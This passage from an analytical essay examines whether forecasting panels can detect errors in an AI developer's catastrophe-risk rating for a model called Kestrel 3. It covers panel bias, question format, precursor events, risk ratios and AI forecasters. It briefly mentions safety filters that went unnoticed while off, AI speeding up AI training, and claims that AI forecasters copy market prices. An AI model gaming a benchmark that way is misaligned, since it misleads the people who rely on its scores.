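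Recruiting more people would not solve this problem, because a larger panel averages out errors that differ from person to person but not a leaning that a whole camp shares. For example, if answers within one camp typically differ from the camp's median by a factor of ten, the median of 60 forecasters from that camp will usually be within a factor of two of the camp's median, but any shared leaning will remain. If the camps are almost equal in size, the overall median can also shift from one camp's answers to the other's when two or three people drop out.

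The factor of 170 may be too pessimistic for a question about one model in one year. The organisers chose those participants because they disagreed, and they disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. In the Institute's survey on biological risk, specialists and generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

### Percentages and odds

Forecasters get little practice with probabilities as small as 2 in 100,000. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) analyses the predictions of 44 superforecasters about 123 world events. It replaces every forecast of 0% with 0.1% and every forecast of 100% with 99.9%, because its formulas cannot handle certainty. The adjustment is sensible for ordinary world events, but for Kestrel 3 it would change a forecast of 0, meant as "negligible", into one fifty times the company's claim.

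People also tend to answer in round numbers. The Wave 9 experts' medians under rapid progress were 1%, 5% and 10%. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest tenth of a per cent would put the field's annual hazard at 0.2% whether Kestrel 3's rating was correct or ten times too low.

The format of the question can matter even more. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they first showed respondents ten probabilities for comparison, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. They then asked respondents to complete "1 in X". The median for extinction through AI fell to 1 in 30 million, a drop by a factor of 600,000.

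The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. Percentages may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while a list containing lightning deaths and future presidents may draw them towards very long odds. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving two groups the same examples, one as percentages and the other as odds.

A member of the Institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expected changing the format to have less effect on experts, most of whom already had well-thought-out views, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect would have to be far smaller for the panel to detect the tenfold error it is supposed to find. If the factor for experts were only a thousandth of the factor seen among the public, changing the format would still move their answers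 by a factor of 600.

Organisers can easily measure the effect in their own panel by asking a random half of the forecasters for a percentage and the other half for odds. If the two medians differed by more than a factor of ten, organisers could not use the panel's absolute estimate to detect a tenfold error in the company's.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's near-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known, which were about AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

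| AI outcome that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
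| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule extending the trend.

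The Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe is right every year until one happens, so people can build a good short-term record with a rule that is useless for estimating the risk of catastrophe. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) gives a similar warning about assuming that things will change more slowly than people expect. This assumption works well over short periods but may mislead forecasters over long ones, for which they get hardly any feedback.

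Accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk, so the organisers can't use these results to decide whether the concerned camp or the sceptics deserve more trust. That might change, since only 38 questions have resolved and many more will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

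Forecasters kept underestimating AI after the tournament. Astral Codex Ten lists, as one of the later failures, a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous math problems. Some specialists consider these misses a single error counted many times, because AI's abilities tend to advance together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a historical rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI.

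Forecasters avoid part of this difficulty when the question is about Kestrel 3, because they can look up the model's test scores instead of guessing when AI will reach them. They still have to predict what people will do with the model, and the tournament's record provides little evidence of how well they can do that.

### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of these forecasts in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they accept that evidence of an existential risk will be somewhat speculative, since it may be too late to act once the evidence is concrete. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and give alien invasion as an example of a risk that governments don't worry much about. They object to basing policy on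 probabilities of long-run, unique or rare events in systems that are not "purely physical".

Astronomers can calculate the probability of a rare asteroid strike from orbits, and insurers can estimate the risk of car crashes, which depend on human behaviour, from millions of past cases. We have neither a reliable theory of AI catastrophe nor a record of past cases, so a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. The essay's subtitle calls this "pseudo-quantification".

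*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities as one tool alongside scenario planning and qualitative predictions. Numbers make it possible to track who has been right about AI progress, which is hard to do with vague statements. This is a good reason to ask for numbers on questions that will resolve, but a weaker reason to trust the same people's estimates of catastrophe, because the tournament's accuracy scores revealed little about long-term risk.

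Aryeh Englander gave another reply in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the site was then called. He pointed out that the essay also described certain restrictive policies as "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restricting AI, then nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that even modest gains in information, useful only for planning one to five years ahead, would save a massive number of lives in expectation. This benefit depends on the gains being real, and a panel that wrongly reassured a regulator about Kestrel 3 could do harm on the same scale.

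Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is convincing against a law that would ban any model whose panel estimate exceeded 1 in 10,000, because changing the question's format or the panel's membership might change the result. It is less convincing against asking a company for evidence because of a very large disagreement. According to Englander's comment, the essay recommends policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. Asking for evidence meets that standard because it imposes little burden if the risk turns out to be tiny.

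### Why outcomes cannot settle the matter

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would take far too long. Ruling out an annual risk above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, which is 3,000 years for ten models.

A shorter period without a catastrophe barely changes the odds. Suppose a regulator thinks that ten models all carry the same annual risk, which is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000. After ten years without a catastrophe, the regulator would put the probability of the lower risk at 50.2%. A catastrophe caused by one of the models would raise the probability of the higher risk to about 91%, but the assessment is meant to prevent such an event.

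### Precursor events

A *precursor* is a lesser event that makes a catastrophe more likely or shows that one could happen. Precursors are more common than catastrophes, so outsiders can check forecasts of precursors much sooner.

Suppose the company arrives at 1 in 100,000 by multiplying two estimates. It expects one serious safeguard failure every ten years and gives each failure a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. If failures happen once a year on average, the company's figure is ten times too low. The chance of two or more failures in the first year is about 26%, compared with 0.5% if the company is right. If three years pass without a failure, the higher rate becomes hard to defend, because it would produce three years without one only 5% of the time.

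Counting failures won't reveal a tenfold error in the estimated chance that a failure leads to catastrophe. If failures are as rare as the company expects but 1 in 1,000 leads to catastrophe, the count will still match the prediction. Counting also works only if someone notices the failures. Anthropic's filters were not running on its contractors' platforms for almost a year before the company knew, and a count made during that time would have missed the gap.

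Abaluck suggests precursors for several kinds of danger. One is how much an AI system can speed up the training of another, which bears on whether AI could begin to improve itself rapidly. He cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small neural network by a factor of about 52, compared with 4 for a skilled person. Evaluators could forecast the result of the same test on larger models before anyone ran it. Another test would measure how many people an AI system with a fixed budget can persuade to buy a product or to exercise that day.

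Such results can come within weeks, but linking them to catastrophe still requires judgement. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to test "conditional trees", a method of generating useful forecasting questions about advanced AI. For the adversarial collaboration, which it ran during the same period, the Institute gave an example of a fairly informative question. A sceptic starts with a 1% estimate of existential catastrophe and gives a precursor event a one-in-five chance. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4%. The rise is substantial for a single question, but it leaves the sceptic far below the concerned camp's 20%.

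### Asking for ratios

People who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on what would double it. Asking how many times as dangerous Kestrel 3 is as Kestrel 2 makes use of this. A concerned forecaster might put the risk at 0.03% for Kestrel 3 and 0.01% for Kestrel 2, while a sceptic puts it at 0.0003% and 0.0001%. Their absolute estimates differ by a factor of 100, but both think Kestrel 3 is three times as dangerous.

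The survey that followed the 2022 tournament provides some evidence that ratios vary less between groups than the forecasts themselves. Among respondents, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and the median expert put it at 2%, about nine times as high. The organisers also asked about the chance of extinction if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was then 1%, 4.4 times their first answer, and the experts' was 6%, three times theirs. These two multiples differ by a factor of only 1.5.

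When the condition was AI that raises world output by more than 15% in a year, the superforecasters again said 1%, but the experts said only 3%, and the multiples differed by a factor of three. This pattern is only suggestive, because the expert medians come from about two dozen people and the definition of extinction differed slightly before and after.

Forecasters could also directly estimate what fraction of the year's risk would disappear if the company shelved Kestrel 3. If the risk is 0.100% with the model in the world and 0.097% without it, that fraction is 3%. Forecasters would not have to preserve a difference of three thousandths of a percentage point across two separate answers, and people who disagree about the 0.100% might agree about the 3%.

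Ratios can't show whether the original estimate was right. If the company's estimate for Kestrel 2 was ten times too low and the new model is equally dangerous, a perfect panel would give a ratio of one, and the new estimate would also be ten times too low. But a series of ratios can show that a risk has grown while its description stayed the same. If each new version is 1.5 times as dangerous as the last, the risk is about eleven times as high after six versions, and a developer that called it "very low" every time would have to explain why.

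### Scoring forecasters on related questions

Organisers could give more weight to forecasters who do well on a task that can be scored. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other participants' answers. The 2022 tournament used this method for its long-range questions, and the experts and superforecasters who scored best gave lower estimates of risk than their peers. That could mean the low estimates are better. However, the superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members have often discussed forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers.

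AI forecasters can answer far more scorable questions than people can. Abaluck's comparison uses ForecastBench, the Institute's ongoing test of AI systems on real events. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. People last answered the questions in July 2024, so Abaluck used two AI models tested in overlapping months to put the older and newer results on one scale. On that scale, the best AI systems still trailed superforecasters in June 2026.

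The gap between AI and superforecasters has since narrowed or closed. Early in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would match them in November. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition open to all, for the first time on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth.

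Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human results date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on. The Institute itself warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

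Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems do little more than copy the betting-market prices they see. Dominus (2026) reanalyzed the benchmark's public data in *The Copier Line* and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse on market questions than the price they had received. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. On an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points, the benchmark's own AI models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored about 71. The best outside systems may depend on prices less than these models do. But no market prices the catastrophe risk of an unreleased model, so a forecaster who needs a market price would have nothing to start from.

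There are other reasons to be cautious about using AI forecasters for Kestrel 3. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. Most of the questions about Kestrel 3 are conditional. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an essay on Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen writes that AI systems sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their reasoning.

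Errors at very small probabilities also barely affect the Brier score. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 100,000 will on average score about 8 billionths of a point worse than one who is correct. The superforecasters' earlier lead over AI was about two million times that difference. A system could therefore top the leaderboard while being wrong by a factor of ten about every very rare event.

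Testing that skill would take a large set of questions about rare events. If a forecaster rates 300 independent events at 1 in 1,000 each and none happens, the true rate is unlikely to be as high as 1 in 100. Similarly, ruling out a true rate of 1 in 10,000 for events rated at 1 in 100,000 would take about 30,000 questions. A human panel could not answer that many, but an AI system could, perhaps with questions about failures of individual machines or industrial sites. Success would show that the system can estimate tiny probabilities, but not that it can forecast how people might misuse an AI model.

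### How large a disagreement should count

Access to a company's unpublished evidence would make a panel's estimates somewhat more precise. METR's reviewers, for example, could judge the arguments in Anthropic's unredacted report on sabotage. But a company's files don't show how many people will attempt an attack or how well health authorities will respond. Suppose inside evidence narrowed the chance of a safeguard failure to within a factor of two. If the chance that a failure leads to catastrophe remained uncertain by a factor of thirty, the overall risk estimate would still be about as uncertain as before.

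A regulator therefore needs a different threshold for each kind of comparison. For absolute estimates, replacing a balanced panel with members of one camp could change the answer by a factor of about 13. If the response format changed it by another factor of five, the combined change would be a factor of 65. Until organisers have measured both effects in their own panel, a reasonable threshold is a gap of about a hundredfold between the panel's estimate and the company's figure. The gap should also appear in both response formats, and at least three-quarters of the forecasters should put the risk above the company's figure, so that one camp alone cannot produce the result.

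A threefold increase is a reasonable threshold for ratios, because the multiples in the tournament's later survey differed between groups by up to a factor of three. For precursors, the company can state in advance how many it expects, and the regulator can step in if the number observed would have less than a 5% chance of occurring under that forecast.

| Comparison | Disagreement that should prompt questions | Would it reveal a rating ten times too low? |
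|---|---|---|
| Panel's absolute estimate with the company's | About a hundredfold | No |
| New model with the previous one | Panel says the risk has at least tripled, but the company's rating is unchanged | Yes, if the new model is ten times as dangerous as the last |
| Number of precursors with the company's forecast | A count with less than a 5% chance if the company is right | Probably within a few years, if the company has underestimated how often precursors happen |

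If the company put Kestrel 3's annual risk at 1 in 100,000 and the panel put it at 1 in 10,000, the regulator would have no good reason to believe one over the other. If the panel said 1 in 1,000 in both formats, and most of its sceptics also put the risk above the company's figure, the regulator should ask the company how it reached its estimate, which safeguards the estimate depends on and what evidence shows they work.
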